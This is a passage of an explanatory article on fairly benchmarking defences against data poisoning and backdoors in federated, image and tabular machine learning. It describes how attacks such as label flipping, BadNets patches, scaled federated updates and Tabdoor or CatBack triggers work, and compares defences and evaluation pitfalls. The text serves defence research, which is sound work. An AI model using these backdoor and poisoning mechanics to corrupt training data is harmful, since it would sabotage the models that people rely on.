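# Comparing data-poisoning defences fairly across tabular, image and federated learning, with the FLPoison benchmark

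## What is a poisoning defence, and what does ranking two of them claim?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples or labels that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. A poisoning defence is a procedure for keeping the model working properly despite this corruption. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few real-world cases, including spammers who sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

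Defences have multiplied since. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), categorises more than 70 of them for image classifiers alone. Anyone choosing one needs to know which works better, and that depends on much more than the defences themselves.

### Poisoning a table, an image set and a federated system

A lender might train a classifier on a table of past loans. Each row is a borrower, with columns for income, debt and whether the borrower repaid. An attacker with write access changes only the last column, turning "defaulted" into "repaid" in some rows. This is label flipping, about the simplest attack there is, and NIST notes that the attacker may need to corrupt a large share of rows to ruin a model. Flipping random rows can do far less damage than flipping the best-chosen ones, according to Cinà and colleagues. Finding the best choice is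 computationally intractable, so attackers use heuristics. Two papers that both test "label flipping" may therefore have tested attacks of quite different strength.

The classic case with images is BadNets, from 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The model learns to associate the patch with that class. A road-sign classifier poisoned this way identifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but identifies a stop sign with the attacker's sticker as a speed-limit sign.

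The third setting is federated learning, in which many devices or institutions (the clients) train one model together without handing over their data. Each client sends a central server a proposed change to the model, and the server averages the proposals. Suppose ten phones are training a keyboard's word predictor, and for one of the model's parameters all ten compute a change of +1. Nine send +1, but the tenth flips the sign, multiplies by 20 and sends −20. The average is −1.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction even though nine of the ten clients were honest.

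### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can touch

The lender's attacker and whoever controls the tenth phone may simply want a worse model. An untargeted attack, also called an availability or indiscriminate attack, is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack is meant to cause wrong answers on a few particular inputs, such as one borrower's application, without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack, like the sticker on the stop sign, makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present, so the attacker has to control some inputs at test time as well as some of the training data.

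Papers disagree about whether backdoor attacks count as targeted attacks. Cinà and colleagues treat them as separate categories, but *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of federated defences, classes backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. Results tables headed "targeted attacks" can therefore be hard to compare across papers, because some may include backdoors and others may not.

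Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In federated learning, a data poisoner corrupts the examples on a client and then lets training run as normal, so the server receives whatever update the bad data produce. A model poisoner manipulates the update itself and can send any vector, as the tenth phone did. Khan and colleagues call the data poisoner much the weaker of the two. A model poisoner could send every update that a data poisoner could produce, and many more.

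In practice, an attack's goal and means tend to go together. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the FLPoison benchmark, notes that model poisoning attacks are mostly untargeted, while data poisoning attacks in federated learning are mostly targeted or backdoor attacks. A defence that does well "against model poisoning" may therefore have done well only against untargeted attacks. Some attacks combine data and model poisoning, for instance by training on images with a trigger and then scaling up the resulting update.

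### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, where photos and typed text are plentiful and private. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server selects some of the clients and broadcasts the current global model $w_t$ to them.
2. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at a local model $w_{t+1}^k$.
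3. The client sends back its update, which is either the new model or the difference from the old one.
4. The server aggregates. Plain averaging gives $w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, where $n$ is the total number of examples.

The broadcast matters because it gives every client the same starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate small samples and averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original model.

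Three versions of this procedure are common in the literature. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient at the current model, and the server takes one step using the average. In FedAvg, each client takes many training steps before the server averages the resulting models. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedOpt, which treats the average client change as a gradient and feeds it to an optimiser on the server that has its own learning rate.

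Reddi and colleagues show that FedAvg is a special case of FedOpt, with ordinary gradient descent on both sides and a server learning rate of 1. Zhang and colleagues set FedOpt's server rate to 1, so under plain averaging with equal weights their "FedOpt" is what Reddi and colleagues would call FedAvg. The remaining difference is whether clients send whole models or changes, which can matter once a defence replaces the average. A rule that shortens overly long vectors gives different results in the two cases, while a rule that uses only the distances between clients gives the same result because the common starting point cancels.

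### Clients whose data differ

If each client receives a random share of the training examples, its loss is, in expectation, the overall loss. This is the IID case (independent and identically distributed). Real phones each hold one person's photos and messages, so their data is non-IID, and a client's loss can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the overall one. Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest, so they can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. Of the 17 federated defences that Zhang and colleagues summarise, ten assume IID data.

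Researchers usually create non-IID data by using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that sum to one, to split an ordinary dataset among clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's class proportions as $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix. Each client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and approaches a single class as $\alpha$ falls to zero.

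The same value of $\alpha$ can produce different amounts of variation between clients in different papers. *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning* (2024) plots splits of a 10-class and a 50-class dataset and finds that, at the same $\alpha$, clients differ more when there are more classes. Papers also define $\alpha$ differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each of the $K$ classes the parameter $\alpha$, whereas Hsu and colleagues' formula gives each class only $\alpha/10$ when there are ten equally common classes.

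The two conventions produce very different splits. With $K$ classes and parameter $a$ per class, the chance that two random examples from one client share a class is on average $(a+1)/(Ka+1)$. For ten classes and $\alpha=0.5$, this is 25% under the first convention and 70% under the second, compared with 10% for IID data. *Rethinking LoRA* describes the milder split, at 25%, as severe.

Skew in the clients' data also lowers accuracy when there is no attacker. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients, with as few as five taking part in each round. As the clients' data grew more different, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35%, while a version with momentum on the server stayed above 75%. A training choice unrelated to security therefore made a difference of about 40 points. A paper that tests a defence on non-IID data needs to include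 the attack-free result under the same training, so that readers can distinguish the attacker's effect from that of the split.

### Where defences act, and what they need

Cinà and colleagues sort defences for centrally trained models by the stage at which they act, and Khan and colleagues sort federated ones partly by what the server knows. Put together, the main kinds look like this:

| Where the defence acts | What it needs | Example |
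|---|---|---|
| On the data, before training | The training set; sometimes also a clean validation set | Removing outliers |
| On the training procedure | The training set and control over how training runs | A vote among models trained on separate subsets |
| On the server's aggregation | The clients' updates; for some rules also a bound on the number of attackers, or a small clean dataset | Taking the median of each parameter |
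| On the finished model | The model's parameters, and often some clean examples | Pruning or fine-tuning |

Data filtering relies on the idea that a poisoned example has to be unusual to affect training. Robust training leaves the bad examples in and limits their effect. For example, if ten models each learn from a separate tenth of the data and vote on each prediction, one poisoned row can affect only one of the ten votes. The line between the two kinds of defence is blurry. One well-known method drops an example when adding it lowers accuracy, which NIST classifies as data filtering and Cinà and colleagues classify as robust training.

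Robust aggregation is a type of defence particular to federated learning. In the phone example, the median of nine +1s and one −20 is +1, so the attack fails. Krum, one of the earliest such rules, keeps the single update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours counted depends on the number of attackers, so Krum needs that number as an input. FLTrust instead trains its own model on a small clean dataset at the server. It weights each client's update by how closely its direction agrees with that of the server's update, and ignores any that point the opposite way.

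Model repair comes last and mostly treats backdoors. Related methods inspect a model for signs of a backdoor or try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign a whole batch of inputs to one class. If the owner can only send queries to a model that someone else hosts, repair may be impossible, and the only remaining option is to filter suspicious inputs at test time. Filtering cannot help against an untargeted attack, because the inputs are ordinary.

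These requirements limit where a defence can run and affect what a comparison measures. A filter that reads training examples cannot run on a federated server, which never receives them. FLTrust and the median can both run there, but only FLTrust has clean data, so a win for FLTrust partly measures the value of that data. This may be worth measuring, provided the difference is stated openly. Cinà and colleagues complain that researchers do not understand how much each such advantage contributes, particularly among methods that inspect or repair a finished model.

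### Two scores

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It is the main score for an untargeted attack, which aims only to lower it. It is almost no help in measuring a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor has little effect on how the model classifies ordinary inputs. Researchers measure backdoors with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

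Evaluating a defence against a backdoor requires both clean accuracy and ASR. A defence that reduced a ten-class model to random guessing would lower the ASR to about 10%, but clean accuracy would also be about 10%. Both scores also need an undefended baseline, meaning the same training under the same attack with no defence (plain averaging, in the federated case). An ASR of 20% is a large improvement if the attack reached 95% without the defence, but a very small one if it reached 22%.

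### What "A beats B" asserts

Written out for clean accuracy, the claim that defence $A$ beats defence $B$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{acc}\big(A, H(A);\,T,b,D,s\big) \;>\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{acc}\big(B, H(B);\,T,b,D,s\big),$$

where $T$ is a threat model, $b$ the attacker's budget, $D$ a dataset, $H$ a rule for tuning each defence and $S$ a set of runs. Most of these usually drop out of the sentence when people repeat it, and a change in any one of them can reverse the inequality.

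The threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, including whether the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. It also covers what the defender knows, such as the number of attackers, which Krum needs as an input.

The budget is the poison ratio or, in federated learning, the adversary ratio, which is the share of clients the attacker controls. Some defences have a hard limit on this budget. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$ for $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, and the guarantee of Bulyan, a related defence, requires the stricter $4f+3\le n$. With 50 clients, that allows 23 attackers for Krum and 11 for Bulyan. At an adversary ratio of 20% (10 attackers), which Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark, both conditions hold. At 30% (15 attackers) only Krum's holds, so ranking the two at that level tests Bulyan outside the conditions its guarantee requires.

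Choosing a dataset also means choosing a model and, in federated learning, a way to split the data among clients. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on federated defences and found that around 30% used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison. When every defence scores well, small gaps between them are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The tuning rule specifies who chose each defence's hyperparameters, with what data and how much effort. Tuning can matter even for undefended training. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, learning rates across about two orders of magnitude gave good accuracy when clients had similar data, but good accuracy required careful tuning when their data differed greatly and few clients took part in each round. If one defence was carefully tuned and its rival ran on default settings, the inequality reflects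 the tuning as much as the defences.

The comparison uses a set of runs because training involves chance in the starting parameters, the order of examples and which client receives which data. Hsu and colleagues averaged five runs for each learning rate, each with a freshly drawn population of clients, even without an attacker to add further variation. With a single run per defence, a two-point gap could come from the defences or from chance, and the results table would not show which.

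## What happened when image-poisoning methods were tested on equal terms?

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues made an early attempt to test image-poisoning attacks on equal terms in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. They reproduced four published attacks, each in roughly the setting its own paper had used, and then changed one part of the setting at a time. They tested no defences, but their study still matters for comparing them, because a defence has little to prevent if the attack already fails when the victim trains in an ordinary way.

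### Four attacks, tested in four different ways

All four attacks aim to make an image classifier give an answer the attacker chose. Their papers present them as clean-label, meaning that each poisoned image still looks correctly labelled to a person.

Feature collision and convex polytope are targeted attacks on one particular image. In feature collision, the attacker takes an ordinary training image $x_b$, say of a frog, and looks for a poison that resembles it but has the features of the target image $x_t$, say an aeroplane:

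$$x_p=\arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, the numbers the last layer uses to pick a class. The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the poison must resemble the frog. A model trained to classify the poison as a frog will tend to classify the aeroplane as a frog too. Convex polytope uses several poisons, constructed so that a weighted average of their features matches the target's.

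The remaining two are backdoor attacks with a small patch as the trigger. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images to make them hard for the model to recognise, then adds the patch, which becomes the easiest feature to learn. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the training images have features like those of an image with the patch, but never show the patch itself.

The original experiments used very different setups. The papers on the two targeted attacks tested them only on models trained with Adam, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), while the backdoor papers used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Only the clean-label backdoor paper used data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. The convex polytope paper limited how much its attack could change each pixel, but compared it with a version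 of feature collision that had no such limit, only the penalty in the formula above.

The experiments also had few trials, with 30 each for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope and ten for the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10. The feature collision experiments mostly used images of frogs and aeroplanes, and the convex polytope experiments used only ships and frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of most experiments, randomly choosing the pretrained model, the target and the images to poison each time.

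### What ordinary training did to the attacks

The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent, first in the reproduced settings and then after each change.

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
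| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (no change) | 80 | 18 |
| Each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (no change) | 2 |

The four attacks rank in a different order in each complete row. With 100 trials, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so chance cannot explain most of the drops.

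Augmentation caused much of the drop in attack success. The hidden-trigger baseline already used SGD and normalisation (rescaling pixel values to a standard range), so the fall in its success rate from 69% to 11% comes from augmentation. The results only partly support the paper's claim that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison. When SGD replaced Adam, convex polytope's success rate fell from 37% to 12% (the paper's text has 19% where its table has 12%), but feature collision's rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

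Architecture mattered about as much. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time against a variant of AlexNet, a network design from 2012, and 4% of the time against ResNet-18, a much more common network. Changing the pretraining dataset had mixed effects. The original "transfer learning" tests had used the same dataset for pretraining and for the poisoned fine-tuning. When the researchers pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, three attacks became far weaker and convex polytope became slightly stronger.

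Some attacks also depended on details that an attacker would have little control over. Flipping the target image left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. Enlarging the hidden-trigger patch from 3×3 pixels to 8×8 raised that attack's success rate from 20% to 69%. Using a 3×3 version of the hidden-trigger patch in the clean-label backdoor attack cut its success rate from 86% to 2%.

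Dataset size mattered even at a fixed poison ratio. In one common setting with 1% of the images poisoned, convex polytope beat feature collision 19% to 2% with 500 training images but lost 4% to 18% with 50,000. The ratio alone therefore does not describe an attacker's budget, and converting budgets between settings is a separate problem.

Adding poisons to a dataset of fixed size had uneven effects too. In a dataset of 2,500 images, increasing the poisons from 25 to 250 raised the success rate of feature collision from 22% to 93%, but that of convex polytope only from 33% to 49%, and did not improve the two backdoor attacks. Convex polytope would have ranked first in a paper that tested 25 poisons but well behind feature collision in one that tested 250.

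### The fixed protocol

Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a benchmark that holds these choices constant. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, and a backdoor may use any 5×5 patch. A seeded random draw picks the targets and the images to poison, so every attack faces the same ones. Victims train with SGD, augmentation and normalisation, in one of two ways:

- **Transfer learning:** the victim keeps a pretrained feature extractor fixed and trains only a final layer on new data. For CIFAR-10 this means 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either knows the feature extractor or has to attack two architectures it has not seen.
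- **Training from scratch:** the victim trains a whole network on the full dataset, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 images or 250 in the 100,000 of TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel pictures in 200 classes.

Each result averages 100 trials, except for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, where the cost limited them to 25.

Under these rules, when the victim trained from scratch, none of the four original attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 or 4% on TinyImageNet. Two newer attacks did better in some settings. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to convex polytope, reached 85% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the feature extractor, 8.5% when the attacker did not, and about 2% when the victim trained from scratch. Witches' Brew, which was designed for training from scratch, averaged 26% in that setting, ranging from 8% on the VGG11 network to 45% on ResNet-18. With training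 from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better than Witches' Brew, at 44% to 32%, although 25 trials are too few to be sure of a gap that size.

### Adding defences to the comparison

The benchmarks that followed covered defences as well. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is a platform for backdoors in pretrained models that people download and reuse. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, produced the largest grid of attacks against defences. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) did the same for untargeted poisoning. *BackdoorBox* (2023) is an open-source toolbox for running backdoor attacks and defences.

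| Benchmark | Attacks | Defences | Image sets | Poison ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | 8 | 14, of which 12 evaluated | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, road signs, faces, ten ImageNet classes | No fixed set |
| BackdoorBench | 20, of which 12 evaluated | 32, of which 16 evaluated | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, road signs, TinyImageNet | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| APBench | 9, plus 2 for unsupervised learning | 8, plus 4 augmentation methods | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, 100 ImageNet classes | 100%, with tests at 20–80% |

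Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack in each setting. When they compared triggers of different sizes, they also kept each attack's drop in clean accuracy below 3%, so that no attack could gain success by greatly reducing the model's accuracy on clean data. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the attack. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the model, cut the success rate of BadNets from 93% to 10%, but that of the latent backdoor, an attack built to survive later fine-tuning, only from 100% to 72%. Most individual defences were also vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

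Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack–defence pairs across four architectures. Testing every combination of 12 attacks, 16 defences, five ratios, four datasets and four models would give 15,360, so about a quarter are missing. Some of these may be unavoidable, since three of the defences rely on batch-normalisation layers, which not every network has.

To rank defences, they combine ASR and clean accuracy into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

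$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})+1}{2}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop from the backdoored model to the defended one. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy by ten points scores 0.9. One that reduces a ten-class model to guessing, lowering the ASR from 95% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 10%, scores 0.51, as it should. The formula assumes that a point of accuracy matters exactly as much as a point of ASR, but a hospital or a photo app might weigh them differently.

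At a 5% poison ratio on a ResNet, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. BadNets, the most used attack in this literature, was among the easiest to remove. Blended, an attack from the same year that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, remained hard to remove. Most defences scored much worse on TinyImageNet than on the three simpler datasets.

The most surprising result is that a higher poison ratio does not always make an attack harder to defend against. Against defences that filter out suspicious examples, ASR mostly rose with the ratio because more poisoned examples got past them. Against several defences that fine-tune the finished model on clean images, ASR rose and then fell sharply as the ratio increased.

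Anti-backdoor learning, which looks for examples with unusual loss early in training, most clearly shows how results can depend on the poisoning ratio. It set aside 500 suspect images in each test against a clean-label attack, and none of them was poisoned at a 5% ratio, while all of them were at 10%. The 10% attack is rather extreme, because in a ten-class dataset it poisons every image of the attacker's chosen class. Two papers could honestly rank the same pair of defences in opposite orders if one tested at 5% and the other at 10%.

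Wu and colleagues found that network architecture also affects backdoors. Three attacks whose triggers vary from image to image generally did worse on VGG19 than on two networks with residual connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. BadNets, however, did especially well on VGG19. Many defences, particularly those that prune neurons, were also sensitive to their hyperparameters.

### Untargeted poisoning in APBench

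In APBench the "attacker" is usually someone protecting their own pictures. They add faint noise to the photos before publishing them, so that the defender, a company that scrapes the photos and trains on them, gets a useless model. This explains the 100% poison ratio, which would be unrealistic for most attackers.

On CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean data reaches 94% accuracy, eight of the nine attacks reduced an undefended model's accuracy to between 6% and 23%. Compressing the training images as low-quality JPEGs restored it to between 69% and 85%. Against six of the nine attacks, JPEG compression did better than adversarial training, which needs far more computation and had long been considered the best defence. Converting the images to greyscale did better than JPEG compression against four attacks and worse against the other five. Greyscale recovered 92% accuracy against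 one attack but only 11% against another, so a paper that tested only two or three attacks could have ranked either defence above the other.

UEraser-Max, a form of aggressive augmentation, reached between 78% and 94% accuracy and performed best against seven attacks. The benchmark and UEraser come from the same researchers, and the benchmark's default settings give UEraser 300 passes through the data, compared with 200 for JPEG compression and 60 for some of the ordinary augmentations. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the result, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

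These attacks weaken quickly when some of the data are clean. Qin and colleagues found them mostly ineffective at low poison ratios. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports that, under its three attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76–84% with 95% of the images poisoned and 88–91% with 80% poisoned. With 80% poisoned, the victim still has 10,000 clean images, so the fair baseline is a model trained on those alone. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports a newer attack that still works when clean data are added, so the weakness of the attacks in the benchmark may not apply to untargeted poisoning in general.

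### What has held up since 2021

The 2021 success rates describe attacks from 2018 to 2020, so they don't measure the present level of threat. The broader finding, that results depend on the test setup, has held up well. The main recent check is *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 new experiments. These took over 170 days of computing and covered about 15 defences, five attacks and four architectures. The datasets ranged from MNIST to ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

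Their results extend the 2021 finding from attacks to defences, with reversals just as large. On CIFAR-100, one of the best defences was neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the model on clean data under the guidance of a second model. It left an ASR of about 25%, with accuracy mostly between 65% and 75%. Meta-Sift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, reached only around 12% accuracy there, even without poisoning. The two swapped positions on ImageNet-1K, where Meta-Sift held the ASR to 1% or less at 66–80% accuracy, while NAD ruined the model. Every other defence there either left the backdoor working or destroyed accuracy, and some did not finish within the time limit.

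That largely contradicts the results on smaller images, which suggested that most defences work with little downside. However, Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default hyperparameters, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. Meta-Sift's collapse on clean CIFAR-100, for example, seems due more to a poor setting than to a flaw in the method.

How well a defence works also depends on the model's architecture. A defence called Trap and Replace cut the ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer, a design that earlier tests rarely included.

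The evidence on poison ratios is more mixed. For spectral signatures, a filter that removes outlying examples, the average ASR on CIFAR-100 rose from 41% at a ratio of 0.5% to 95% at 20%, in line with BackdoorBench. For NAD, it fell from 33% at a ratio of 1% to about 20% at 5%, which seems to match the other half of the BackdoorBench pattern. But one of the five attacks, the clean-label backdoor Narcissus, cannot exceed a ratio of 1% on CIFAR-100, because a whole class is only 1% of the data. The averages at 5% and 20% therefore appear to leave out one of the hardest attacks, which alone could explain the drop for NAD.

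Narcissus also makes the 2021 finding that clean-label backdoors barely worked under the fixed protocol out of date. On CIFAR-100, the defences that reduced Narcissus's success the most did so by cutting the model's accuracy below 10%.

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine the other half of the score, how much a defence reduces performance on clean inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* separates overall clean accuracy from the preservation of benign performance, and *TARE* calls for comparison with a twin model that was never poisoned. The measured loss can depend on the reference model. If a clean model scores 94%, the poisoned one 92% and the repaired one 91%, the repaired model is one point below the poisoned model and three below the clean one. The score used in BackdoorBench counts only the one-point drop from the poisoned model.

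### Limits of the image benchmarks

Most of the images are tiny. BackdoorBench uses images of at most 64×64 pixels. APBench includes an ImageNet subset, but it has only 20,000 training images. On that subset, JPEG compression restored accuracy to only 32–41%, against 72% for a clean model, so its good results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over. Small images are also common in the wider literature. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

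The triggers are mostly fixed, and the test trigger is nearly always identical to the training one. Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets patch after training on CIFAR-10. A model trained with the patch in the top-left corner also responded to it in the top-right, but not at the bottom. An attack success rate measured with the patch exactly where it was in training may therefore overstate how well a sticker on a real object would work.

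Adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, are scarce. About 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defence, and in their own experiments they tested every defence against the same five attacks. This is partly because a comparison of many defences needs attacks that can be used against all of them, while an adaptive attack has to be built for one defence at a time. A high rank in such a comparison is therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know the defence.

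Many defences also receive clean data that a real victim might not have. BackdoorBench gives its fine-tuning defences clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, trained only its last layer on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and reached 80% accuracy. A defender with that many clean images could discard the poisoned model and do the same, so a repair that leaves accuracy below 80% does worse than starting again.

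## What changes when the data are tables?

The image benchmarks could hold every attacker to one rule, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The rule works because all pixels share a range and people barely notice small changes to them. The columns in a loan table have no common scale, so a change of 8 is trivial for a borrower's income, huge for the number of dependants, and meaningless for a category such as the purpose of the loan.

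Columns also constrain one another. Many programs store a category in one-hot form, with a yes/no column for each possible value, and exactly one of them must be "yes" in any row. CIC-IDS2017, a table of network traffic, has columns for both the standard deviation and the variance of packet lengths, so the second must be the square of the first. An attacker who changes only one of these two creates an impossible row.

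Researchers have no agreed way to measure how noticeable such an edit is. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) and *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) both name this as an open problem.

For tabular data, many practitioners prefer gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to neural networks. When Tajalli and colleagues trained models on Forest Cover Type, a table of land plots, XGBoost classified 96.5% of clean rows correctly, compared with 94.6–96.9% for three neural networks. Several image attacks and defences cannot run on trees, because trees have no neurons to prune and no gradients for an attacker to use.

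Many tables are also small or have imbalanced classes. A popular house-price table has 1,460 rows, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In a standard credit-card table, 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate.

### Poisoned regressions and the TRIM defence

Models trained on tables often predict a number, such as a price or a dose. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, which predicts the number as a weighted sum of the columns. They scaled all the data to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker add rows with any values in that range. Their strongest attack usually starts from real rows, moves each recorded answer to the opposite end of the range, and then adjusts the rows step by step to maximise the trained model's error.

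Their defence, TRIM, assumes that the table has $N$ rows, of which $p$ are poisoned and $n=N-p$ are clean:

1. Pick $n$ rows at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Compute the residual of all $N$ rows, meaning the gap between the prediction and the recorded answer.
3. Keep the $n$ rows with the smallest residuals and refit the regression to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept rows stops changing.

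TRIM therefore searches for the parameters $\theta$ and the set of rows $I$ that together give the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I},\theta)\quad\text{subject to } |I|=n$$

Some poisoned rows may remain, but only those close to the fitted line, which do little harm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, at the best solution, the mean squared error on some set of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean rows is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone, where $\alpha=p/n$. For $\alpha=0.2$ the factor is 1.25. The guarantee does not cover the remaining clean rows, which could be the unusual patients or houses. The algorithm may also stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution.

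TRIM was tested on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with 1,400 records from each, poison ratios of 4% to 20% and results averaged over five runs. Without a defence, the attack multiplied the model's error by up to 156. With TRIM, the error was never more than 1% above the clean model's. Older methods from robust statistics did far worse. In one case, Huber regression, which gives large residuals less weight, left the error 3.3 times as high as it was with no defence.

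TRIM had two advantages in this test. It received the exact number of poisoned rows, and the attack targeted ordinary regression rather than TRIM. The rival methods also had an advantage, because Jagielski and colleagues tried several settings of each and kept the best.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected that a real defender does not know the poison ratio and has to guess it. They showed that TRIM leaves poisoned rows in the data if the guess is too low and discards good rows if it is too high. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses. As the guess increases, the training loss falls steeply while poisoned rows remain and then levels off. iTrim chooses the guess at which the loss levels off.

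iTrim consistently beat TRIM in a test with 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression. However, the researchers set TRIM's assumed poisoning rate to 14%, while the true rate never exceeded 10%, so the size of iTrim's advantage partly reflects that setting.

Müller and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion about Huber regression. They used a simpler attack, Flip, which keeps a real row's columns but moves its answer to the far end of the range. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the average error of the six other models by 15–32%, but Huber regression's rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Without a filter, Huber regression did better than five of those models did after iTrim had cleaned their data. This is probably because Flip produces very large residuals, which Huber regression is designed to withstand, whereas the 2018 attack produced rows that resembled the real ones.

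The kind of model matters just as much. Jagielski and colleagues' faster attack, StatP, puts poison at the corners of the range and works well against linear models. When Müller and colleagues used it on a neural network, 10% poison raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few real rows lie in those corners, so a flexible model can fit both the poison and the real data.

### Backdoors made of ordinary values

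Pleiter and colleagues adapted backdoors to tables in an attack called Tabdoor. Its out-of-bounds trigger sets a column above its normal maximum by 10% of the column's range. A model learns this trigger easily, but a person checking the data could spot it. The in-bounds trigger sets three important columns to their most common values, which are ordinary individually but never appeared together in a clean row. On four real datasets and three neural networks for tables, both triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost every case, with at most 3% of the rows poisoned.

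CatBack, the attack by Tajalli and colleagues, adds categorical columns to the trigger. It first turns each category into a number according to how often it occurs:

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}$$

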